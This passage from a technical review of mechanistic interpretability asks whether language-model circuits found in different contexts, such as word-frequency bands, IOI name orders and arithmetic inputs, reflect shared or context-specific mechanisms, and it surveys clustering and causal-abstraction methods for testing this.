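| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Rare and common words appear to have their own circuits. In every model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap more than two from different bands. The gaps are small, from 0.013 to 0.032, but their confidence intervals exclude zero. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words also work well on common words, while circuits for common words lose about 20 percentage points on rarer ones.

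These circuits are much less specialized than they first appear. Averaged over all conditions, a circuit was only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on the condition it came from than on the others. Differences in circuit size explain the lopsided transfer. In the four larger models, ACDC kept more edges for rare words, and these larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

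The researchers also asked what the edges outside the common part of the circuits contribute. They began with a strict core of edges found in all five conditions, added a condition's own edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition. The transfer efficiency is

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

An efficiency of 100% means that the added edges help equally in all conditions, and one near 0% means that they help only in the condition where the search found them. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 in that condition and 0.733 in the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

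The paper describes the edges added in this calculation as those found in only one condition, but the gains match the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit in all five models. The calculation may therefore have included edges that three or four conditions share, which one would expect to help in other conditions. If so, the high efficiency is weaker evidence about edges unique to one band. Other results still count against those edges. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches for their band, and they had an accuracy of zero by themselves.

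In the largest model, the strict core alone copied correctly on only about 12% of the prompts, compared with 88% for the full circuits. But a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters. This looks like redundancy of the kind described above, in which no single edge has to be present every time. Circuits from separate searches in the same band also worked about equally well on each other's prompts (the ratio of accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017), even though only about a quarter of the edges in the largest model's circuits appeared in all three searches.

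### Swapping states between bands

Similar performance could still come from different computations, so the researchers ran interchange interventions. They took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, patched it into another prompt, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, the patch produced that answer at least 94% of the time at the best layer. Success rates for prompt pairs from the same band and from different bands differed by at most 0.004.

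This shows that later layers can use the result in the same way for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence that the model computes the result in the same way for both, because the patch worked best at a late layer (layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model, for example), where the residual stream may already contain the finished answer. At the first three layers, the patch never transferred the answer.

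The researchers did find one real difference between rare and common words. When they converted the residual stream at each layer into a prediction, the prediction reached its final form at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. So the same circuit can need more layers to produce an answer on some inputs.

### Keeping edges or whole components

The apparent quality of a circuit also depends on what the test leaves intact. An edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges and ablates all others. A source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. If the search selected one of a head's hundred outgoing edges, the source-level test keeps the other ninety-nine as well.

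In the largest model, this raised the strict core's accuracy by 0.85, to almost 1, and in the smallest it raised it by 0.22. A source-level test would therefore have made the incomplete core look like a nearly perfect circuit. Such a test can also make two circuits seem interchangeable when each relies on edges that the search did not select. Studies that list attention heads instead of edges usually have this problem, so transfer between two lists of heads is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than transfer between two lists of edges.

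### A test where the mechanisms really differ

A method that never finds separate mechanisms would also show no effect of word frequency. To check that their method could find them, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue at the start of the prompt, the model should find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. After the other cue, it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different answers.

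Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of each model. If they did, removing the attention heads in the last three of the four layers would spoil copying but not recall, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers would do the reverse. Six models showed this pattern, and the researchers then ran the procedure they had used for the frequency bands on those six.

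| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a circuit on new prompts | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Circuits of these sizes would have a similarity of 0.141 by chance. The transfer efficiency between rules was −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule slightly reduced performance on the other. The procedure can distinguish two mechanisms when they use different parts of the network, but the researchers selected these models because their routes were separate. In a pretrained model, two mechanisms might share most of their components and differ at a few edges, and this control doesn't show whether the procedure could tell them apart.

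### A second task and the gaps that remain

The researchers repeated part of the study with a subject–verb agreement task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number in between. They extracted another 75 circuits. In the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches within a band. A core shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy.

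The lopsided transfer seen in the copying task did not recur. Circuits for rare subjects were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred worse rather than better. This supports the view that circuit size caused the earlier asymmetry. In one model, with 410 million parameters, circuits had a small advantage on their own band (0.019) that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

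Small effects are hard to rule out. On the copying task, the study could reliably detect only advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Edges from a circuit's own band had an advantage of about 0.02, which the researchers attribute to the type of ablation because it vanished under zero ablation. But three of the five models barely functioned under zero ablation, so there was little left to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage was also not significant, but transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%.

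The study did not search for position-specific circuits or for differences between features inside a component, though it found slight differences in how the importance of shared edges was spread over positions. Rare and common words could use the same edges at different positions, or send different signals along them, and the circuits would still transfer perfectly.

### What this means for the evidence from IOI

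When Rai and colleagues compared variants of a task, the most common outcome was transfer in only one direction. This result alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the frequency bands produced a similar pattern with no sign of them. The explanation must differ somewhat here, since Rai and colleagues gave all circuits in a model the same number of edges. But a search limited to a fixed number of edges can still select edges that cover both variants when run on one variant, and edges that cover only one when run on the other.

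Failure in both directions is harder to attribute to one circuit simply containing more of what the model needs, because the fuller circuit should still work on the other variant. In the copying task, repeated searches returned very different edges, but the circuits still worked on each other's prompts, so search noise did not cause transfer to fail. This makes it more likely that the failures between IOI prompts with names and with letters, which occurred both ways in all three models, reflect a real difference.

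The two studies used different methods, so their results are only roughly comparable. Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG, kept 5% of the edges and measured the logit difference. The frequency study used ACDC, let circuit size vary and counted how often the circuit's top word was right. Accuracy is a less strict measure, because a circuit can lose much of the model's preference for a word and still rank it first. Some of the failures that Rai and colleagues found might disappear if measured by accuracy, and the frequency study might have found larger gaps using the logit difference. As a check, the frequency study also scored edges with EAP-IG, and the largest advantage on a circuit's own band was 4.6 percentage points. In the larger models, though, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits hardly worked.

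A frequency band is a different kind of context from name order. When only the vocabulary changes, the rule, the sentence structure and the position of the answer stay the same, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to use another mechanism. When the order of the names changes, the answer moves and different clues can identify it. The clusters that Franco and colleagues found with ACC++ depend on name order and on the directions of the signals, neither of which the frequency study examined. Its negative result shows that different edges are not proof of different mechanisms, but it doesn't rule out that the mechanism changes with name order.

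Deciding whether two circuits reflect one mechanism also requires a standard for how similar their computations must be. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behavior, then compare internal representations. If two models share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. They wrote six methods for detecting whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting. Their equivalence score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Whether the sorting methods count as one mechanism depends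 on how much detail one cares about. The test compares whole models, so it would need adapting to compare two kinds of prompt in one model.

### Tests for a context-specific mechanism

No single test settles the matter, but together the following would make a strong case:

1. Repeat the search several times in each context on new prompts. Circuits from different contexts should differ more than repeated circuits from one context. As a rough standard for a stable circuit, Méloux and colleagues suggest an average similarity above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.
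2. Run each circuit on the other context's prompts, keeping only the selected edges. It should do clearly worse than the circuits found there, in both directions and at several circuit sizes.
3. Remove each proposed route from the full model. This should damage performance in its own context and leave the other mostly unharmed. If nothing happens in either, look for backups by removing more components together.
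4. Find what sets the switch and change it. Patching in its value from the other context should make the model depend on the other route. The patch has to come before the model has worked out the answer, or it may only transfer the answer itself.
5. Make sure that neither context allows a shortcut, such as always choosing the first name, that a circuit could use even if the model doesn't.
6. Repeat the tests with another search method, another type of ablation and another performance measure.
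7. Apply the whole procedure to a case with two known mechanisms and to a random split of prompts from one context. It should find a difference in the first and none in the second.

The small transformers with two rules pass the first three tests. The evidence for IOI is still fragmentary. The transfer study points to a difference between names and letters, but it used one search per variant and didn't identify what the model does differently. For name order, the traces suggest which signals differ, but nobody has yet run the fourth test on them.

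## Can inputs be sorted by the mechanism they use?

Every test for a context-specific mechanism compares at least two groups of prompts. For names and letters, or for the two name orders, researchers could guess the groups from the wording. When they have no good guess, they can cluster prompts by their attribution scores, or propose candidate algorithms and find the inputs on which each one describes the network.

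### Clustering prompts by their edge scores

Rai and colleagues add a single step to the usual search. They sort the prompts into groups before averaging any scores, then run an ordinary search in each group. Their sorting method is called DCD-Cluster (DCD stands for data-driven circuit discovery):

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. Each prompt now has a vector with one entry per edge, about a million entries in Llama.
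2. Find the smallest set of top edges that holds 99% of the prompt's total absolute score. Give these edges a 1 and all others a 0.
3. Compress each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, which places K centers and assigns each prompt to the nearest one.
5. Search for one circuit in each group.

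If five edges score 6, −3, 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the first three account for 9.9 of the total absolute score of 10, so the vector becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. This step discards the size and sign of the scores, which can matter. In the ReLU switch, when the comparison prompts flip c, the edge c → h1 has opposite scores for the two values of c, but both scores become 1. The two kinds of prompt then differ only at a → h1 and b → h2. If the comparison prompts keep c the same, the two vectors have no edge in common. How easily the two kinds of prompt can be separated therefore depends on the comparison prompts.

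The method also cannot separate prompts that send different signals along the same edges. Franco and colleagues recorded this difference when they clustered their circuits.

Prompts from different tasks separated cleanly. Rai and colleagues mixed about 1,000 prompts from two tasks for GPT-2 small, three tasks for Qwen and four for Llama. The method found seven clusters each in GPT-2 and Qwen and eleven in Llama, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, circuits from the IOI clusters were faithful on IOI prompts and almost useless on sequence completion, and vice versa. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked on both tasks. This is a good check of the method, but these prompts could also have been sorted by reading them.

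### Clusters within one task

Prompts from a single task are harder to sort. The clearest candidates are the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit transferred to the other variant, such as IOI with names and IOI with letters. For these tests, Rai and colleagues gave the method the number of variants, but not the variant each prompt belonged to.

The clusters matched the variants well. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits from these clusters clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker, one-sided pattern. But random splits also produced a boundary in two of the seven pairs, and with so few cases, a difference of five to two is weak evidence. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently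 better than splitting the prompts at random.

Inputs can also fall into separate clusters when they seem to use the same mechanism. In GPT-2 and Llama, the simplest variant of sequence completion formed a cluster almost entirely its own, even though the circuits for all three variants had worked on each other's prompts. Any change in wording can create a cluster if it shifts enough scores.

The most interesting result may be that, in GPT-2, most IOI prompts that mention the indirect object first fell into one cluster and most that mention the subject first fell into another. In Qwen and Llama, the two orders shared a cluster. Franco and colleagues found the same division in GPT-2 with a very different method. The transfer scores are also consistent with it, at least in one direction. On subject-first prompts, GPT-2's circuit for indirect-object-first prompts had a faithfulness of 0.52, compared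 with 0.85 for the circuit found on subject-first prompts. On indirect-object-first prompts, the subject-first circuit scored 0.55, compared with 0.59 for the circuit found on those prompts. Patching every edge directly gave a similarly lopsided result.

### Starting from candidate algorithms

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, work in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes on the 1,000 possible inputs. They then wrote seven small causal models of what the network might be doing. Each has the inputs X, Y and Z, one intermediate variable P, and an output O. In one of them, the network adds the first two numbers first:

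P = X + Y, O = P + Z

Two other models add a different pair first. In three more, P is one of the numbers before any addition. The last is the trivial model, in which P is the complete sum and O = P. It is consistent with any network that gets the sums right, but it doesn't explain how the network adds.

Interchange interventions can distinguish these hypotheses. For example, if some part of the network holds X + Y, moving its state from a run on 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 into a run on 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 should replace 6 with 8 and change the answer to 16. The answer should be 13 if that part holds only X, and 15 if it holds the complete sum. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness of a circuit.

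For each hypothesis and layer, a method was trained to find the 256 dimensions of the residual stream where the swaps worked best. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the trivial one was only partly accurate. X + Y was the most accurate of the three partial sums, probably because X is available when the model processes Y, but Z is not.

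A partly accurate hypothesis is hard to interpret. If 70% of the swaps succeed, the hypothesis might be right about most inputs and wrong about the rest, or it might be wrong in general and often give the right answer by coincidence.

### Combined causal models

Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow the hypothesis to depend on the input. A combined causal model consists of several causal models with the same inputs and outputs, plus a partition that assigns every input to exactly one of them. If Δⱼ is the set of inputs assigned to model j, its intermediate variable is

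Pⱼ(x) = the value that model j gives, if x is in Δⱼ; empty otherwise

For example, the combined model might add X + Y first when X is at most 3, add Y + Z first when X is 4 to 6, and use the trivial model when X is larger. On 2 + 5 + 4, the variable for X + Y is 7 and the others are empty. On 5 + 5 + 4, the variable for Y + Z is 9 and the others are empty. This rule is an illustration and was not found in the network.

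The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

In the example, 400 of the 1,000 inputs are assigned to the trivial model, so the strength is 0.6. There is a trade-off between strength and accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but a strength of 0. Assigning them all to X + Y raises the strength to 1, but many of the swaps then fail.

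To find the partition, the researchers draw a graph for each hypothesis, with one node for every input. Two inputs have an edge of weight 1 if swaps between them succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one direction works, and no edge if neither does. The accuracy of the hypothesis on a group of n inputs is the average weight over all pairs:

accuracy = 2 · (sum of the weights) / (n(n − 1))

For each hypothesis, the algorithm takes the best-connected inputs first and adds more as long as the accuracy stays above the threshold. For example, three inputs with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5 have an accuracy of 2.5/3 = 0.83, which meets a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.9. The algorithm then assigns the largest group to its hypothesis, removes those inputs, and repeats. It assigns any remaining inputs to the trivial model. Because the method is greedy, it may miss a larger group that a full search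 would find.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than single hypotheses at accuracy thresholds of 0.9 and above, and combining all of them covered the most. This advantage disappeared at a threshold of 0.8.

The second task used logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), in which each NOT can be absent and AND can be OR. There are 64 possible inputs. A network could evaluate the bracket first, or move the outer NOT inside and evaluate X OR NOT Y. At layer 10, one pair of hypotheses together covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each alone covered less than half. Another combination raised coverage from at most 50% to 75%. At a threshold of 0.8, every hypothesis covered all 64 inputs by itself, so combining them could not increase coverage.

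The algorithm chooses the groups using the same swaps that determine their accuracy, so some of the coverage could be luck, though probably not much. Even if every pair of inputs passed by chance with a probability of 0.7, a greedy search through 64 inputs would typically find a perfect group of only about a dozen inputs. Systematic coincidences are a bigger worry, because there are only two possible answers and different hypotheses will often predict the same one.

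### What a partition has in common with a context variable

Adding a node g for the group number turns a combined model into something close to a labeled causal graph. In the addition example, the edges from X and Y into the variable for X + Y have no effect when g is 2 or 3, so that condition becomes their label. The group number has the same role as c in the ReLU switch.

But a researcher can add g to the diagram whether or not the network computes anything like it. The greedy algorithm returns a list of inputs, and there may be no simple rule behind the list. The accuracy is also measured only on swaps within a group. If the network used g, changing g should move an input from one route to the other, but the method doesn't include this test.

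The groups may not correspond to different mechanisms. In the 88% result, one hypothesis is that layer 10 holds the operator in front of X, which appears directly in the input. The other is that layer 10 holds the first term after the network has applied the outer operator to it. These could be an earlier and a later stage of one computation, with the network further along by layer 10 on some inputs than on others. In the copying experiments, the same circuit similarly needed more layers to settle on rare words than on common ones.

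Conversely, a network can represent which group an input belongs to without using that information to select a mechanism. In those copying experiments, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* located the information that distinguishes frequency bands in 12 to 32 dimensions of the residual stream, but found no sign that the bands had separate mechanisms. So being able to read an input's group from the activations isn't enough to show that the network uses a different mechanism for each group.

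### Finding the switch and changing it

The decisive test is to change the internal state that selects the route. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) come close to this in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow an instruction either to rely on a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is London, or to ignore it. When asked for the capital of France, the model should answer London in the first case and Paris in the second.

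They first looked for the layers where the model takes in the instruction. They could switch the answer by replacing only the attention outputs at the last token in layers 12 to 16 with those from a prompt with the opposite instruction. When they switched the model from Paris to London in this way, London remained improbable until after layer 24, so the patch probably transferred the decision about which source to use rather than the answer itself.

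They then searched layer 16 for a single direction u that carries this decision. To set it by hand, they replaced the part of the residual stream h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + s·u

The researchers changed a single number, s, in one layer. They used s = 6 to make the model follow the statement and s = −6 to make it answer from memory. With this intervention and no instruction in the prompt, the model gave both answers correctly for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction and no intervention.

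The same direction also worked in the original instruct model, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the switch. With this direction, the original model reached 73% without any examples of the task, well above its score with written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

This is still only part of the test, because Minder and colleagues measured which answer the model gave, not which components it then depended on. A full test would change s, ablate the components that retrieve each answer, and check that only those for the selected answer affect the output. The two routes also seem to share some parts, since neither answer could be transferred by patching without layer 24.

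*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests how a selecting state interacts with what it selects. The researchers injected a signal at one position and checked whether the model reported a position and, if so, which one. "Gate heads" affect whether it reports a position at all, and "router heads" affect which position it reports. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another, the model mostly reported the second position, but the gate outputs still influenced whether it reported any. Swapping the two sets of heads separately showed what each contributes, which a list of active heads would not.

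### How many groups?

Until someone finds a switch, the number of groups is partly a matter of choice, and more groups always appear to fit better. Suppose a study finds K circuits and scores each prompt with whichever circuit works best:

best-of-K = (1/n) Σₓ maxₖ f(Cₖ, x)

Adding a circuit, even a useless one, can never lower this score. Rai and colleagues use the score only to check that the circuits together cover the test prompts, and they compare it with the score for random groups.

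At the extreme, every prompt has its own group. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete trace of the network on one input is always available as an explanation, and that this trace proves the network gives that output. But the trace isn't concise or illuminating, and it doesn't predict the output for the next prompt.

Automatic rules for choosing K, the number of groups, give inconsistent answers. DCD-Cluster uses the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data with no groups. On the mixed-task prompts for GPT-2, it gave between 6 and 12 groups, depending on the clustering method. On sets with only two or three variants of one task, it typically gave 10. Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the true number of variants in those tests, which a researcher with unlabeled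 prompts could not do.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, charge a price for each group instead. They cluster different continuations of a single prompt rather than different prompts, and they use the meaning of the text as well as attribution scores, but the principle carries over. In simplified form, they minimize

cost = H + βD, where H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of items in group k, and D is the average distance between an item and the center of its group. H is 0 for a single group and rises as the items spread over more groups. If β is close to 0, all items are in one group, and if β is very large, each item has its own group.

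A rare mechanism is harder to separate than a common one. Suppose there are two kinds of prompt, with identical attribution vectors within each kind and a distance d between the kinds. The center of each group is its median, which Cho and colleagues also use for attributions. If the kinds are equally common, splitting them lowers D by 0.5d and raises H by 0.69, so splitting is worthwhile when βd is above 1.4. If one kind makes up only 5% of the prompts, splitting lowers D by 0.05d and raises H by 0.20, so βd has to be above 4. The rare mechanism must therefore differ about three times as much to get its own group. Sorting can still detect a rare mechanism that would vanish in an average.

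No value of β is inherently correct. In one example, Cho and colleagues raised β step by step and found that the smaller clusters kept many of the important features of the larger ones they came from. Reporting several levels of detail may be more honest than defending a single K.

Describing each prompt as a selection from a shared list of parts would avoid the need for groups. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for a short description of the parameters that matter on each run, using parts that many runs share. An unusual prompt then needs an unusual combination of parts rather than a new group. But the paper notes that researchers want a short description of the computation, and that a short description of the parameters is only a stand-in for it.

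### Assigning new prompts

An explanation that sorts prompts into groups also has to state which group a new prompt belongs to. Otherwise, someone can choose the circuit after seeing which one works, and the groups can't be used to make predictions. Pîslar and colleagues could list every possible input for the addition and logic tasks, which is impossible for sentences in general.

With DCD-Cluster, one could assign a new prompt by scoring the edges on it and picking the cluster with the nearest center. This requires a counterfactual prompt and a run of the full model, so the assignment already uses much information about how the model handled the prompt. Rai and colleagues leave the problem open, as well as what to do with clusters that have no description a person can understand. A fair test would assign held-out prompts before measuring any circuit on them, then check whether each prompt's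 assigned circuit does better than both the other clusters' circuits and a circuit from a random group of the same size.

### What a study could publish

A study that has found groups that pass such a test can report them in several ways, which the ReLU switch helps to compare. When the comparison prompts have the other value of c, the circuit for c = 0 omits only the edge b → h2, and the circuit for c = 1 omits only a → h1.

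| Format | What it contains for the switch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Union | All six edges | That a and b never affect y on the same prompt |
| Shared core | The four edges c → h1, c → h2, h1 → y and h2 → y | Both of the inputs that the switch selects between |
| One representative per group | Two circuits of five edges each | What decides which circuit applies, and how much prompts vary within a group |
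| Graph with conditions | All six edges, with a → h1 off when c = 1 and b → h2 off when c = 0 | Nothing important here, but someone has to find and test c |

A union is the safest choice if the aim is to include everything the model might use. Pooling the prompts gives roughly the same result.

A shared core makes sense when the circuits differ only because the search is noisy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in its copying task. If the groups use different mechanisms, the same procedure removes the parts that distinguish them. For the switch, the core is empty if the comparison prompts keep c the same.

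Franco and colleagues represent each group of prompts with the circuit from a single prompt, which includes any noise from that prompt. DCD-Cluster searches again over all the prompts in the group, which reduces the noise but may average over differences that the clustering missed.

A graph with conditions is the most informative format and the hardest to produce. The closest existing example for a language model comes from Arora and colleagues, who traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers below 100. They sorted the neurons into 256 clusters. For each cluster in the circuit for 18 + 24, they drew a map with the two numbers on the axes and colors showing the cluster's attribution score on each problem. One cluster tends to be active only when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. The maps attach conditions to groups of neurons rather than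 to edges, and the conditions describe on which problems the neurons contributed, not what would happen under an intervention. The maps also require every input to fit on a grid, which is possible for two-digit addition but for few other language model tasks.
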